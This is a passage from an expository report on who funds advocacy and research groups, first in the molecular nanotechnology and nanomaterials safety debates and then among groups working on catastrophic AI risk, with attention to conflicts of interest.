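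The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) wrote about weapons, arms races and economic disruption, and also about how to build molecular machines. On one web page, it estimated how fast a molecular device would have to work. It argued that the technology would be worthwhile even if a device took 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) to process its own weight in material, about as long as an inkjet printer takes to print its own weight in ink.

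### Promoting the technology and warning about it

Critics have accused both groups of promoting the technology whose dangers they warned about. Foresight's own publications support this. In its 2004 fundraising appeal, Foresight declared its first goal achieved and described the next stage as "making molecular nanotechnology (MNT) happen sooner rather than later". Asking supporters to help speed up the technology suggests that Foresight did not mainly fear it.

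Its newsletter encouraged the same reading of events. In the November 1990 issue, *Nanotechnology Progress* (Drexler, 1990) reported on laboratory methods of evolving proteins. Russell Mills, another contributor, described experiments at MIT in which chemists fired methane molecules at a nickel surface until they stuck, and wrote that this "confirms the assembler concepts" in Drexler's book. The experiments showed that force can drive such a reaction, but no machine put a chosen molecule in a chosen place, which was the disputed part of the idea.

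Foresight sometimes objected when other people wrote about the dangers. In January 2004, a California report on nanotechnology mentioned molecular machines only as "plagues of self-replicating nanobots", like those in Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*. Peterson complained to a committee of state legislators that the report left out the field's original goal (Foresight Institute, 2004). In an undated letter to the US president, published on the website Edge, Drexler listed the benefits of molecular machine systems, mentioned no risks, and urged that the systems become "a central priority" of federal nanotechnology research.

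The founders' answer to this charge was already in *Engines of Creation*. Drexler argued that commercial and military competition would produce the technology whatever campaigners did, and that local bans would only drive it underground or abroad. He concluded that it was safer for a large, open consortium to develop it first, with sealed laboratories for risky experiments and factories that could make only approved products.

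If he was right about competition, promotion and precaution belonged together. Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing worked on guidelines for responsible development from 2000 to 2006. A co-author's biography in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* includes a summary of the guidelines, which lists the theoretical feasibility of self-replicating molecular nanotechnology first and the need for controls and built-in safeguards fourth.

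The argument depends heavily on the premise that somebody will build the technology anyway, and Foresight's donors had reasons to want that to be true. Some had companies in the field. Others had a personal reason, because Foresight had close ties to the cryonics movement, whose members pay to have their bodies frozen after death in the hope of later revival. People frozen in the 1990s could expect revival only with something like the cell-repair machines Drexler described. Merkle was a director of Alcor, a cryonics organisation, and Drexler was on its scientific advisory board.

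### The scientific dispute over Drexler's proposals

By 1998 Foresight's annual conference drew about 300 people, including more than 120 from universities and government laboratories, and the Nobel laureate Steven Chu gave the keynote. Most of these scientists did not accept the assembler. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, declined as real expertise grew. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at Rice University, credited Drexler's books with "a tremendous effect on the field" but called Drexler "almost a bystander" by then.

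Smalley's judgment was awkward for Foresight, which had once claimed him as an ally. In 1993 its newsletter reported approvingly that he used the word "nanotechnology" in the same sense as Foresight, and he attended its conferences in 1995 and 1997.

Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in 2001, and in an exchange of letters with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, that an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each of the many atoms that move at once in a chemical reaction. He said that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, which make proteins in living cells, bring molecules together in the right position without gripping every atom.

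Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out many materials, including steel and silicon crystals. Drexler said his factories would instead use mechanical arms to press reactive molecules together in a dry, controlled space. Smalley did not accept that this would make the right reactions happen, and ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of scaring children.

Drexler told GiveWell that his critics had misunderstood him. He called "building atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popular version of his idea, and said the idea did not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object. His critics had some grounds for their reading, since he had written in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", though he also noted there that some things would be beyond them.

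Drexler's concept had changed as well. His 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, gave calculations for machines that work by mechanical positioning, and a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven replaced the swarming assemblers. Writers on the subject do not always say which version they are attacking or defending. In 1999, Merkle still told MIT Technology Review that self-replicating assemblers were the most likely route.

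GiveWell also interviewed two physicists with more specific doubts. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham thought the method would work only with a limited range of materials. Richard Jones of the University of Sheffield doubted that engineers could get from soft, protein-like machines to the hard ones in Drexler's designs. Neither thought the whole idea impossible. GiveWell knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation, and did not try to judge the technical arguments.

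### The 2003 act and the 2006 review

In December 2003, President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which gave a legal basis to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme. An earlier version, which the House of Representatives passed that May, called for a study of molecular manufacturing. In the final act, Congress instead asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to determine the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly" for making materials and devices at the molecular scale.

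The change of words mattered because a study of self-assembly alone could have been completed without addressing Drexler's disputed claim that machines could hold and place molecules. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as strands of DNA do when they pair up in solution. Chemists already used it, and few doubted that it worked. However, the act also asked for a study of responsible development that would consider self-replicating machines.

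According to Foresight's history, which cites a 2004 paper by Drexler, worries about the dangers pushed his version of nanotechnology out of the federal programme. This explanation comes from the side that lost, and many of the scientists who ran the programme thought the idea was wrong, so they would have had reason to leave it out even if nobody had feared it.

The National Research Council's 2006 review of the federal nanotechnology programme discussed Drexler's proposals over four pages, under a heading about "site-specific chemistry" for large-scale manufacturing. According to GiveWell's summary, the review committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not regard them as a reliable basis for prediction. It wrote that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such manufacturing systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

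The committee found the work hard to assess because it was neither conventional science, which looks for new knowledge, nor conventional engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. It recommended funding experiments to link the abstract models to laboratory results.

The committee had neither refuted nor endorsed Drexler, so his supporters and critics could both cite its report. Its recommendation was the most useful part, since only experiments were likely to settle the matter. Britain's Royal Society had been harsher, writing in its own report that it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. GiveWell notes that the society gave the subject only two pages and seemed to have the older idea of the assembler in mind.

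### Independence and influence

The historian Patrick McCray has studied Drexler as one of several Californians who combined engineering calculations with sweeping visions of the future. In *California Dreamin'* (2012), he writes that such people drew money from wealthy entrepreneurs, private foundations, investors and curious citizens. Working outside the usual system freed them from oversight and peer review, but it often left them at the margins. Some chose to work this way. Drexler joked at the 1998 conference that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because he had never applied for one.

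Scattered funding gave Foresight freedom. It kept defending molecular manufacturing, which Nobel laureates had dismissed, and no government agency or large foundation could stop it by withdrawing a grant. But its members had joined because they believed in the technology. If Foresight had concluded that molecular manufacturing was impossible, it would probably have lost many of them at once, along with the entrepreneurs.

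It is less clear that the small budget caused the lack of influence. The better-funded Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies had more of Washington's attention, but it dealt with products already on sale, while Foresight focused on molecular manufacturing, which did not exist and which most chemists doubted ever would. GiveWell similarly thought in 2015 that policy research on molecular manufacturing might have little effect without more agreement on its feasibility, and might be better left until then. More money for white papers would probably not have produced that agreement.

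More money for experiments might have made a difference. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. Foresight's whole income in 2011 was $155,235, roughly a hundredth of the $15 million a year that would require. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, whose purpose was research, had an income of $2,194 in 2013. In the LiveForever Club's *Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM)*, the institute says that much of its work was so novel that it could not, or would not, have found funding elsewhere. Critics would say that the work was unconvincing, and with so little money neither side could test its explanation.

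Foresight may have tried to gain influence by moving towards the mainstream. In 2005 it renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute and narrowed its mission to nanotechnology, according to the reference entry *Foresight Institute*. It also began a weekly digest on nearer-term uses such as clean water and energy. The roadmap project, which had foundation and company sponsors, started the same year. The timing is consistent with pressure from funders, but equally consistent with a decision to do useful work until molecular machines could be built.

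### Foresight's turn to AI

Artificial intelligence was part of Foresight's programme long before the subject brought in much money. Drexler's 1986 book described machines that would automate engineering design, and the first post on Foresight's blog, in May 2000, announced a paper on how to build a general AI. The institute held a conference on molecular manufacturing and advanced AI in 2010.

By about 2018 the Foresight Institute was also running an annual meeting on coordination between AI organisations. *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope*, a fundraising appeal from the institute, names OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic AI risk, among those it brought together. The appeal also asks supporters for $20,000 to host ten discussion evenings in 2019, which suggests that these organisations were not contributing much money.

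Foresight now awards grants, including some for AI safety, and has a manager for an "AI node" in Berlin. Its income grew more than eighteenfold between 2020 and 2024, to $9.4 million, $8 million of it from gifts. Grantable's *The Foresight Institute*, a summary of tax data, counts 11 grants that Foresight made in 2024, worth $779,000. It does not give their subjects, so the share that went to AI safety is uncertain. Foresight also works on biotechnology, neurotechnology and space, and some of the new money may have been for those.

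Public records contain little information about who funds Foresight. Granted AI's *The Foresight Institute*, which draws on private foundations' tax returns, lists $186,000 in grants from three foundations. Even if all of it arrived in 2024, it would account for little more than 2% of that year's gifts. The rest could have come from individuals, companies, public charities or donor-advised funds, and the data may also be missing some foundation grants. In a text reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Foresight says it is "entirely funded by your donations". Donations do make up nearly all of its income, but "your" suggests many small donors, while a rise in gifts from $2.9 million to $8 million in one year suggests that a few people or institutions gave a lot.

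According to the Foresight Institute's staff page, its board includes people from two investment firms, Lionheart Ventures and 100 Plus Capital, and from Agoric, a blockchain software company. They could gain if the fields Foresight supports do well. Nothing shows that they have steered a grant, but a list of the main donors and a published conflict-of-interest policy would help outsiders judge the institute's independence.

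Charity Navigator's rating page, *The Foresight Institute*, marks the institute down for not publishing its tax form on its website. The site now offers the 2024 form and an auditor's report, so the criticism is mostly out of date.

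## Foundations, companies and campaigners in the nanomaterials debate

While the Foresight Institute was defending machines that nobody had built, other groups were asking whether manufacturers and the American government were doing enough to check the safety of nanomaterials already on sale. A large foundation funded the best-known of these groups, and companies, government agencies and smaller foundations supported the rest. The groups worked on much the same question within a few years of each other, so readers can compare their answers to see how far they varied with their funding. Congressional auditors and a committee of scientists also checked some of the figures, a kind of scrutiny few think tanks face.

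### Pew's project at the Wilson Center

Pew launched the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in April 2005 with up to $3 million over two years. It later renewed its support, and the project was still publishing in November 2010. Congress created the project's host, the Wilson Center, in 1968, and the center receives both public and private money. The project's entry in its own public database of nanomaterial safety research lists Pew as the source of its entire budget of $1.5 million a year.

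Pew Charitable Trusts named five advisers at the launch, two of whom worked for companies with an interest in the subject. Linda Fisher was a vice-president of the chemical company DuPont and had been deputy head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Stan Williams was a research director at Hewlett Packard. The others were the editor of *Science*, an Oxford scientist and a former federal health official.

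The project described itself as "not an advocate either for, or against, particular nanotechnologies", and its chief science adviser, Andrew Maynard, told Congress that it was a non-partisan, non-advocacy organisation. *Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies*, by its funder, Pew Charitable Trusts, lists "pressing for increased resources" for risk research among the project's tasks, along with encouraging industry agreements to supplement federal rules. These descriptions can both be accurate. The project was a think tank that took no side on whether a given nanomaterial should be sold, but it campaigned for its firm views on what the government should spend and regulate.

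Those views matched what Pew believed before it provided any funding. At the launch, its president, Rebecca Rimel, said that nanotechnology's long-term success would depend on tackling possible health and environmental problems early. Pew appears to have chosen people who already shared its views, and there is no evidence that it pressured them. Maynard told the House Science Committee in October 2007 that his opinions did not necessarily reflect those of the Wilson Center or Pew, but such disclaimers are routine and cannot rule out this kind of selection.

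Maynard also had ties that would not appear in the project's accounts. He had spent five years at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, and had been the first co-chair of the government working group whose research plan he later criticised. This inside knowledge made him a better critic, but his former employer stood to gain from his advice, because he recommended that agencies such as NIOSH fund or carry out much of the new research.

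### Counting federal spending on safety

The project's most influential claim was that the government spent far less on nanomaterial safety than it said. That claim is hard to test because the government published two different totals for 2006. In its budget reports, the National Nanotechnology Initiative counted $37.7 million of research whose primary purpose was to understand and address risks, about 3% of the $1.3 billion that federal agencies spent on nanotechnology. Its February 2008 research plan listed 246 projects worth $68 million. This total was higher because it also included work on measuring instruments and medical uses.

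The project's staff read the published abstract of each research project and classed it as highly relevant to risk, substantially relevant, of some relevance, or marginal. They classed their own project as marginal. Maynard (2008) reported in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, his April testimony to a House committee, that only 62 of the government's 246 projects were highly relevant. They accounted for about $13 million, roughly a fifth of the $68 million.

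| Who counted | What they counted | Total for 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Government research plan | All 246 listed projects | $68 million |
| Government budget report | Research mainly about risk | $37.7 million |
| Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | "Highly relevant" projects in the government's plan | $12.8 million |
| Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | "Highly" or "substantially" relevant projects in the plan | $28.9 million |
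| Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | "Highly relevant" projects in its own, fuller database | $20.4 million |
| Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | "Highly" or "substantially" relevant projects in its own database | $37.8 million |

The last figure almost equals the government's budget total, although the two lists may not contain the same projects. Maynard disclosed all of these numbers in an annex or a footnote, but his summary gave legislators only the lowest. He also contrasted the $13 million with about $24 million in Europe. Using the $20.4 million from his own database would have closed most of that gap, though a fuller search might have raised the European figure too.

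Judging a project's relevance from its abstract also leaves room for interpretation. In February 2008 David Rejeski, director of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, said that 40% of the listed projects were highly relevant, as quoted in the organization's *Federal Nanotech Risk Research Plan Still Comes Up Short*. Two months later Maynard counted 62 out of 246, or 25%.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 119 projects from the shorter budget list. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) reports that 22 of them were not mainly about risk. Many of the 22 explored how nanotechnology could clean up pollution or detect hazards. They cost about $7 million, which leaves roughly $31 million of the official total. GAO blamed the reporting system, which had no better category for such projects, and did not accuse anyone of inflating the figures.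 It also found that the total left out some research relevant to safety, such as studies of how drug-carrying particles interact with cells.

GAO therefore supported the project's complaint about the figures, but found a much smaller error than the project had. It was less critical than the project of how the government chose and coordinated its research, calling the process for setting priorities "reasonable overall" and the coordination generally effective. Some environmental and industry groups, like Maynard, wanted a more centrally directed programme, but GAO thought this might be hard to reconcile with the way the government funds research.

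In December 2008 a National Research Council committee examined the longer list and was much harsher. The committee wrote in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy*, a chapter of its report, that most of the 246 projects concerned basic nanoscience or new applications and had no explicit link to risk. It called the government's use of the list "highly misleading". According to *Nano Safety Research Plan Questioned* (2008), a summary from the American Institute of Physics, the committee also praised the plan for identifying many specific topics that needed more research.

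The project and its allies welcomed this as confirmation. Pew titled its announcement *Panel Blasts Federal Nanotech Risk Research Strategy* (2008), and a coalition statement published by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) said that the report "echoes concerns our organizations have raised". The report was less independent of these groups than the statement suggested. The National Academies' roster lists Maynard and John Balbus of EDF among the committee's 15 members, and Richard Denison, an EDF scientist, reviewed the draft. Denison had already assessed the plan in *NNI's new strategy*, where he credited the government with publishing its project list but thought that key elements of a full strategy were missing.

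One committee member, however, came from the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, and a DuPont scientist was among the reviewers. The federal office that coordinated the nanotechnology programme paid for the review and disliked its conclusion, which gives that conclusion extra weight.

The sponsor replied within a month. In the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Response to the National Research Council Review* (2009), officials complained of factual errors and argued that the committee had misunderstood the medical projects. They said they had counted only the part of each project's budget that paid for safety work such as toxicity tests. If a $1 million drug project spent $100,000 on such tests, the government would count $100,000. Someone classifying whole projects by their abstracts would probably mark this one as marginal and count nothing.

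This is a fair objection to the project's method as well as the committee's. But the government had not published the amount it counted for each project, so outsiders could not check its sums. Maynard had made that complaint in April, and it was the best-supported and most lasting part of his case. GAO returned to the subject in 2012 and found that reported safety funding had risen to $90 million in 2010, about 5% of the nanotechnology total and half of the 10% Maynard had asked for. It still could not tell whether 18% of the projects it reviewed were mainly about risk.

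### The inventory of consumer products

The project's other well-known product was a list of consumer goods said to contain nanomaterials. The list began in 2005 with 54 products and passed 1,000 in August 2009, when Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotech-Enabled Consumer Products Top the 1,000 Mark* (2009) called it the most comprehensive source of its kind in the world. Rejeski used the list in testimony to the Senate in April 2008. The same day, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Consumer Products* announced that new nanotechnology products were reaching the market at three or four a week. That rate matches the growth of the list, from 212 to 609 products in about two years, but the list's growth measures how fast the staff found products, which may differ from how fast companies launched them.

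The list included products on sale to consumers if somebody, usually the maker, claimed that they used nanotechnology and the claim seemed reasonable to the staff. The project did not test the products, and its website said so and warned that some might not contain nanomaterials.

Berube, Searson and colleagues, in *Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies* (2010), tested the product list in January 2010 by looking up all 391 products that came up in searches for carbon, gold, silver or iron. They confirmed that 49% were available to buy and 20% were not. They could not tell for the remaining 30%, often because the web links were dead. Of the 27 gold products, nine turned out not to use nanotechnology. The maker of one brand of tennis racket told them that its rackets contained no carbon nanoparticles. They concluded that the list was not reliable enough to show how widespread nanotechnology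 was.

Berube's team also relied on manufacturers' websites, so it could not confirm what the products contained. Its grant came from the National Science Foundation, a leading member of the federal programme that the project was criticising. That is worth knowing for the same reason as Pew's funding, but it does not change the evidence of the dead links and the racket maker's denial. The project had already begun to address part of the problem in 2009 by marking products that were no longer available.

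The best evidence comes from *Nanotechnology in the real world* (Vance, Kuiken and colleagues, 2015), a later study that Rejeski himself co-wrote. The study rebuilt the list, with researchers at Virginia Tech doing much of the work. For 71% of the 1,814 products listed, there was not enough information to support the claim that they contained nanomaterials, and for about half, the material was not identified. The list also left out most computer chips with nanoscale parts, because their makers do not advertise them as nanotechnology.

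Others who used the number often dropped its caveats. GAO kept them, writing of products that "may contain nanoscale materials", but Bloomberg Law's *Nanogovernance* reported that a survey had "found nanomaterials" in more than 1,300 products. Berube's team counted over 700 academic publications that cited the list. People came to treat a count of marketing claims as a count of nanomaterials, and the larger number made regulation look more urgent, as the project wanted.

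IEEE Spectrum's *Reconsidering The One Thousand Nanotech Consumer Product Inventory* reported a blogger's suggestion that the list kept growing because the project behind it wanted to secure its standing with the government. The suggestion is plausible, since any think tank benefits when people quote its numbers, but it came without evidence. Staff collected no new data in 2010 or 2011, and the list has since fallen behind other databases. *Toward Product Safety and Circularity*, a 2025 review, puts it at just over 1,600 products, compared with more than 10,860 in the largest database.

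### The ETC Group and the call for a moratorium

The ETC Group, a small Canadian advocacy organisation, had campaigned against genetically modified crops and the patenting of seeds under its earlier name, the Rural Advancement Foundation International. In 2002, and again in its January 2003 report *The Big Down*, it called on governments to stop the commercial production of new nanomaterials until they had assessed the consequences. It was concerned about toxicity and also feared that a few large companies would control the technology through patents, and that new materials would ruin poor countries that depend on exporting raw materials.

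The group took no money from nanotechnology companies. In its reports from that decade, it thanked private foundations such as the CS Fund, a family foundation in California, and public bodies including SwedBio, a Swedish aid programme, and Canada's International Development Research Centre. None of these funders stood to profit from a ban. But foundations worried about corporate control of farming had an obvious reason to choose a group that shared their worry, so selection for existing views is as likely here as it was with Pew. As with Pew's project, the group held its views before it received the nanotechnology grants.

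The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the subject in 2003, after ETC's report had attracted wide attention, including from the Prince of Wales. Their 2004 report rejected a moratorium but recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous, and that people avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible until more was known. It could not settle ETC's political argument about corporate power, which did not depend on whether the particles were safe.

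### Two groups that companies paid for

Rice University in Texas launched the International Council on Nanotechnology in 2004. Companies such as DuPont, Intel and Procter & Gamble helped fund it, and the university invited academics, officials and campaigners to take part. In October 2004, the *Washington Post* reported that several environmental and citizens' groups had declined, largely because of the industry funding. Their absence made the council look more like an industry body, which gave other campaigners a reason to stay away.

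The council also had a connection to government through its executive director, the chemist Vicki Colvin. When she testified to the House Science Committee in October 2007, she also directed Rice's Center for Biological and Environmental Nanotechnology, which the National Science Foundation funded. A year later she was on the National Research Council committee with Maynard.

The council's work was more useful to critics than its funding might suggest. It ran a free database of published studies on the hazards of nanomaterials, and it commissioned social scientists and toxicologists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to survey how companies and laboratories protected their workers. The researchers found that many organisations claimed to have special safety programmes for nanomaterials, but the practices they described were mostly the ordinary ones for handling chemicals. That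 the council paid for this work suggests it did not exist to reassure the public.

Maynard, whose salary came from a foundation, told Congress that the council was one possible model for joint public and private research. His main model was the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. One of his conditions for such a body was that its funders' business interests must not affect how research was chosen or evaluated. He said companies could not do the work alone because many of the questions were too general for any one firm and the public often doubted research run by industry.

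The NanoBusiness Alliance was founded in 2001. *Innovative and responsible governance of nanotechnology for societal development* (Roco et al., 2011) lists it among the field's national and international trade associations. The alliance lobbied for federal research spending and generally preferred existing law to new rules for nanomaterials. Some of Drexler's supporters blamed it for the removal of molecular manufacturing from the 2003 act, since the subject frightened investors.

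Officials also met regularly with the alliance. When they responded to the charge that they had consulted nobody outside the government, the National Nanotechnology Initiative listed "annual meetings with the NanoBusiness Alliance" among its contacts. The list also included public meetings and open comment periods, which campaigners could use.

### The Nano Risk Framework

In 2005 the Environmental Defense Fund, then called Environmental Defense, began working with DuPont on a voluntary procedure for companies that handle nanomaterials. They published a draft in February 2007 and the final Nano Risk Framework that June. In its six steps, a company describes the material and its use; profiles its properties, hazards and exposures from manufacture to disposal; evaluates the risks; considers ways to manage them; decides what to do and records the decision; and reviews the decision as new information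 arrives. Where data are missing, the company is supposed to assume the worst reasonable case.

Environmental Defense had a policy of taking no money from its corporate partners, but it could still gain from working with DuPont. The charity got influence over a large company and a success to show its donors, and DuPont got the approval of a respected environmental group. DuPont particularly needed that approval because it had agreed in 2005 to pay more than $16 million to settle EPA charges that it had withheld information about a toxic chemical used to make Teflon.

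In April 2007, between the draft and the final version, about twenty groups published an open letter rejecting the scheme. They included the ETC Group, Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace, the United Steelworkers and the American trade union federation AFL-CIO. They argued that companies had often used voluntary schemes to delay binding rules, and that a company and one invited charity should not set the terms of a public question. They had refused to take part even as sceptics, because they expected the partners to use their presence to make the scheme look legitimate.

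The partners answered that the framework was meant to inform regulation, not replace it, that they had invited comments from anyone and revised the draft in response, and that materials were already on the market while the law lagged behind. The procedure also led to real restraint at DuPont, which tried it on three of its own materials. After assessing tiny iron particles meant to clean polluted groundwater, the company decided not to use them on its sites until it knew more about what became of them, though this use mattered little to its profits.

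The letter's general point about voluntary schemes soon gained support. In January 2008 the EPA asked companies to report on their nanomaterials voluntarily. A year later, 29 companies had reported on 123 materials, and the EPA estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had gone unreported. Only four companies had agreed to more detailed testing. Many voluntary schemes had appeared by then, and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Publications* lists a comparison of them by Daniel Fiorino from November 2010. The weak response to the EPA shows that few companies volunteered much when not required to, though it does not show that the Nano Risk Framework was a delaying tactic.

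Despite this quarrel, both sides criticized the federal plan. At a public session of the National Research Council committee in May 2008, William Kojola of the AFL-CIO called it a list of projects "cobbled together to look like a strategy", and DuPont's Terry Medley asked who would carry it out and how anyone would measure its success. Companies wanted public safety research because it saved them money and reduced the risk of a scare, and unions wanted it because their members breathed the dust. A group's source of funding made little difference to whether it thought there was enough research. Funding corresponded much more closely to the remedy a group favored, whether a moratorium, binding rules or a voluntary code.

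### Social scientists on government grants

Congress had required the federal programme to study nanotechnology's effects on society, and in 2005 the National Science Foundation set up university centres to do it. The two largest were at Arizona State University, with about $6 million over five years, and at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with about $5 million. Roco and colleagues describe the Arizona centre's approach as "anticipatory governance". Its researchers tried to foresee how the technology might develop, discussed it with the public, and worked alongside laboratory scientists during their research.

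Critics charged that the centres eased public acceptance of a technology the government had already decided to promote. The charge has some merit, because the foundation was the leading sponsor of the research whose consequences the centres were to study. In 2006 it also put education and ethical, legal and social questions in one budget category of $35.7 million, so the same category covered teaching people to welcome nanotechnology and asking whether they should. Mihail Roco, the foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology, wrote the 2011 article with the directors of both centres. They called governance "essential for realizing economic growth" before they mentioned public health.

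French campaigners made a similar objection when their government held a national debate on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010. They disrupted the meetings, arguing that taking part amounted to acceptance.

The centres' work does not fit the charge very well. In 2008 the Arizona centre and its partners ran the National Citizens' Technology Forum, in which panels of ordinary people in six places studied the use of nanotechnology and other methods to enhance human abilities. The share of panellists who expected the benefits to exceed the risks fell from about four-fifths before the discussions to about two-thirds afterwards. The Santa Barbara centre's researchers carried out the unflattering survey of workplaces. Two Arizona scholars, Ira Bennett and Daniel Sarewitz, asked in the title of a 2006 article whether the government's research on social effects was "too little, too late".

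A milder version of the charge is that researchers who depend on the agency promoting a technology can freely criticise how it is developed, but may be less likely to ask whether it should be developed. This is harder to answer, because the centres' reports cannot show whether anyone avoided that question.

In *Environmental Reform Organizations and Undone Science in the United States* (2010), the sociologist David Hess studied what environmental and other campaign groups wanted to know about the hazards of nanomaterials. He used the term "undone science" for research that such groups say the public needs but that nobody funds or finishes. The groups could not pay for toxicology research themselves, so they had to ask the government for it, and they disagreed about what should happen to the products in the meantime. Hess's method misses research gaps that nobody has noticed, and campaigners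 may call for research that scientists have good reason to think unpromising.

Federal spending fits his account. GAO found that in 2006 NIOSH, whose job is to protect workers, spent all of its nanotechnology research money on risk. The EPA spent 82%, the National Science Foundation 6%, and the standards agency NIST 3%. But NIOSH had only $3.8 million and the EPA $3.7 million, while the National Science Foundation's 6% came to $21 million. More than half of the government's safety research therefore depended on the National Science Foundation, whose main purpose was to advance science. It and NIOSH had funded the 22 projects that GAO judged not to be about risk.

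## Who pays for the AI risk groups

Groups concerned with catastrophic AI risk have received most of their money from a few people who made fortunes in technology. They have had far more than Pew's project, the best-known group in the nanomaterials debate, which had $1.5 million a year. Some of these donors also hold shares in AI companies, above all Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, so part of the funding for groups that watch those companies rises and falls with the companies' value.

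### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

Moskovitz and Tuna set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune. Its latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets, according to *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Protos. Coefficient Giving, which is legally separate, studies causes and recommends grants, most of which Good Ventures pays for. Coefficient began as a project inside GiveWell, the charity evaluator that looked into Drexler's proposals in 2015.

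The couple supplied most of the $7 billion Coefficient had given away by September 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that it had already spent more than twice as much in 2026 as in all of 2025 and was on track to give $2 billion for the year. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story from November, puts the total since 2014 at more than $8 billion.

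Much of this money went to global health, farm animals and other causes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave more than $580 million, about a twelfth of the $7 billion, to build a field of researchers on catastrophic AI risk. That includes $30 million in 2017 for OpenAI, then a little-known non-profit laboratory, which later made ChatGPT. Tuna told the Chronicle that bias and job losses deserve attention too, but Coefficient plans to focus most of its AI work on what it considers the biggest dangers, such as a system that designs a deadly pathogen.

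Coefficient has been trying to rely less on its founders' money. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre at Stanford University, Tuna said more than $200 million of the money it directed in 2025 came from other donors. Berger's comparison implies that it spent less than $1 billion that year, so other donors may have supplied over a fifth. It is unclear how much of that went to AI groups, and the outside money Coefficient has publicised most was for global health.

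### Tallinn, Longview and the Future of Life Institute

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given about $150 million since 2019, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds they can contribute to, and the same essay credits it with $198 million for reducing AI risk. Because Longview directs other people's money, a gift that passes through it can appear in two funders' totals.

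Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has received two unusually large gifts. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, some of it from Open Philanthropy. Musk co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year. In March 2023 he signed the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in July he announced his own AI company. Critics suspected that he wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up. Even if they were right about Musk, the institute had its own reasons for the letter and no longer needed his money.

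The Future of Life Institute no longer needed its earlier donor's money because of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the institute a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose makers had sent him the coins unasked. The gift was worth about $665 million on paper. The institute probably received less in cash, because the price of such a coin tends to fall when a large holder sells, but still enough to run for many years without Coefficient. One person had supplied most of the institute's wealth, but he had already handed over the whole gift and could not take it back, so he had little leverage over the institute.

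### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the most prominent donor in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where evidence suggests each dollar will do the most good. His foundation opened the Future Fund in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million that year. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates the loss to AI safety work at roughly $32 million a year.

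Some groups lost instalments they had already budgeted for, and others had to worry about repaying money they had spent. American bankruptcy law lets administrators recover payments that a company made in the two years before it failed, if it was insolvent at the time and received nothing of similar value in return. Gifts meet the second condition, so even recipients who knew nothing of the fraud could be made to repay them. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California, decided to return a grant of $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruist projects, agreed to pay back about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

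Open Philanthropy invited groups that had lost FTX money to apply to it instead. The offer kept some of them going and made the field more dependent on a single grantmaker.

FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reports that a sale of the shares in 2024 raised $884 million to help repay FTX's customers. None of the gain went to the groups that had lost their grants.

### Money for work on present harms, and public money

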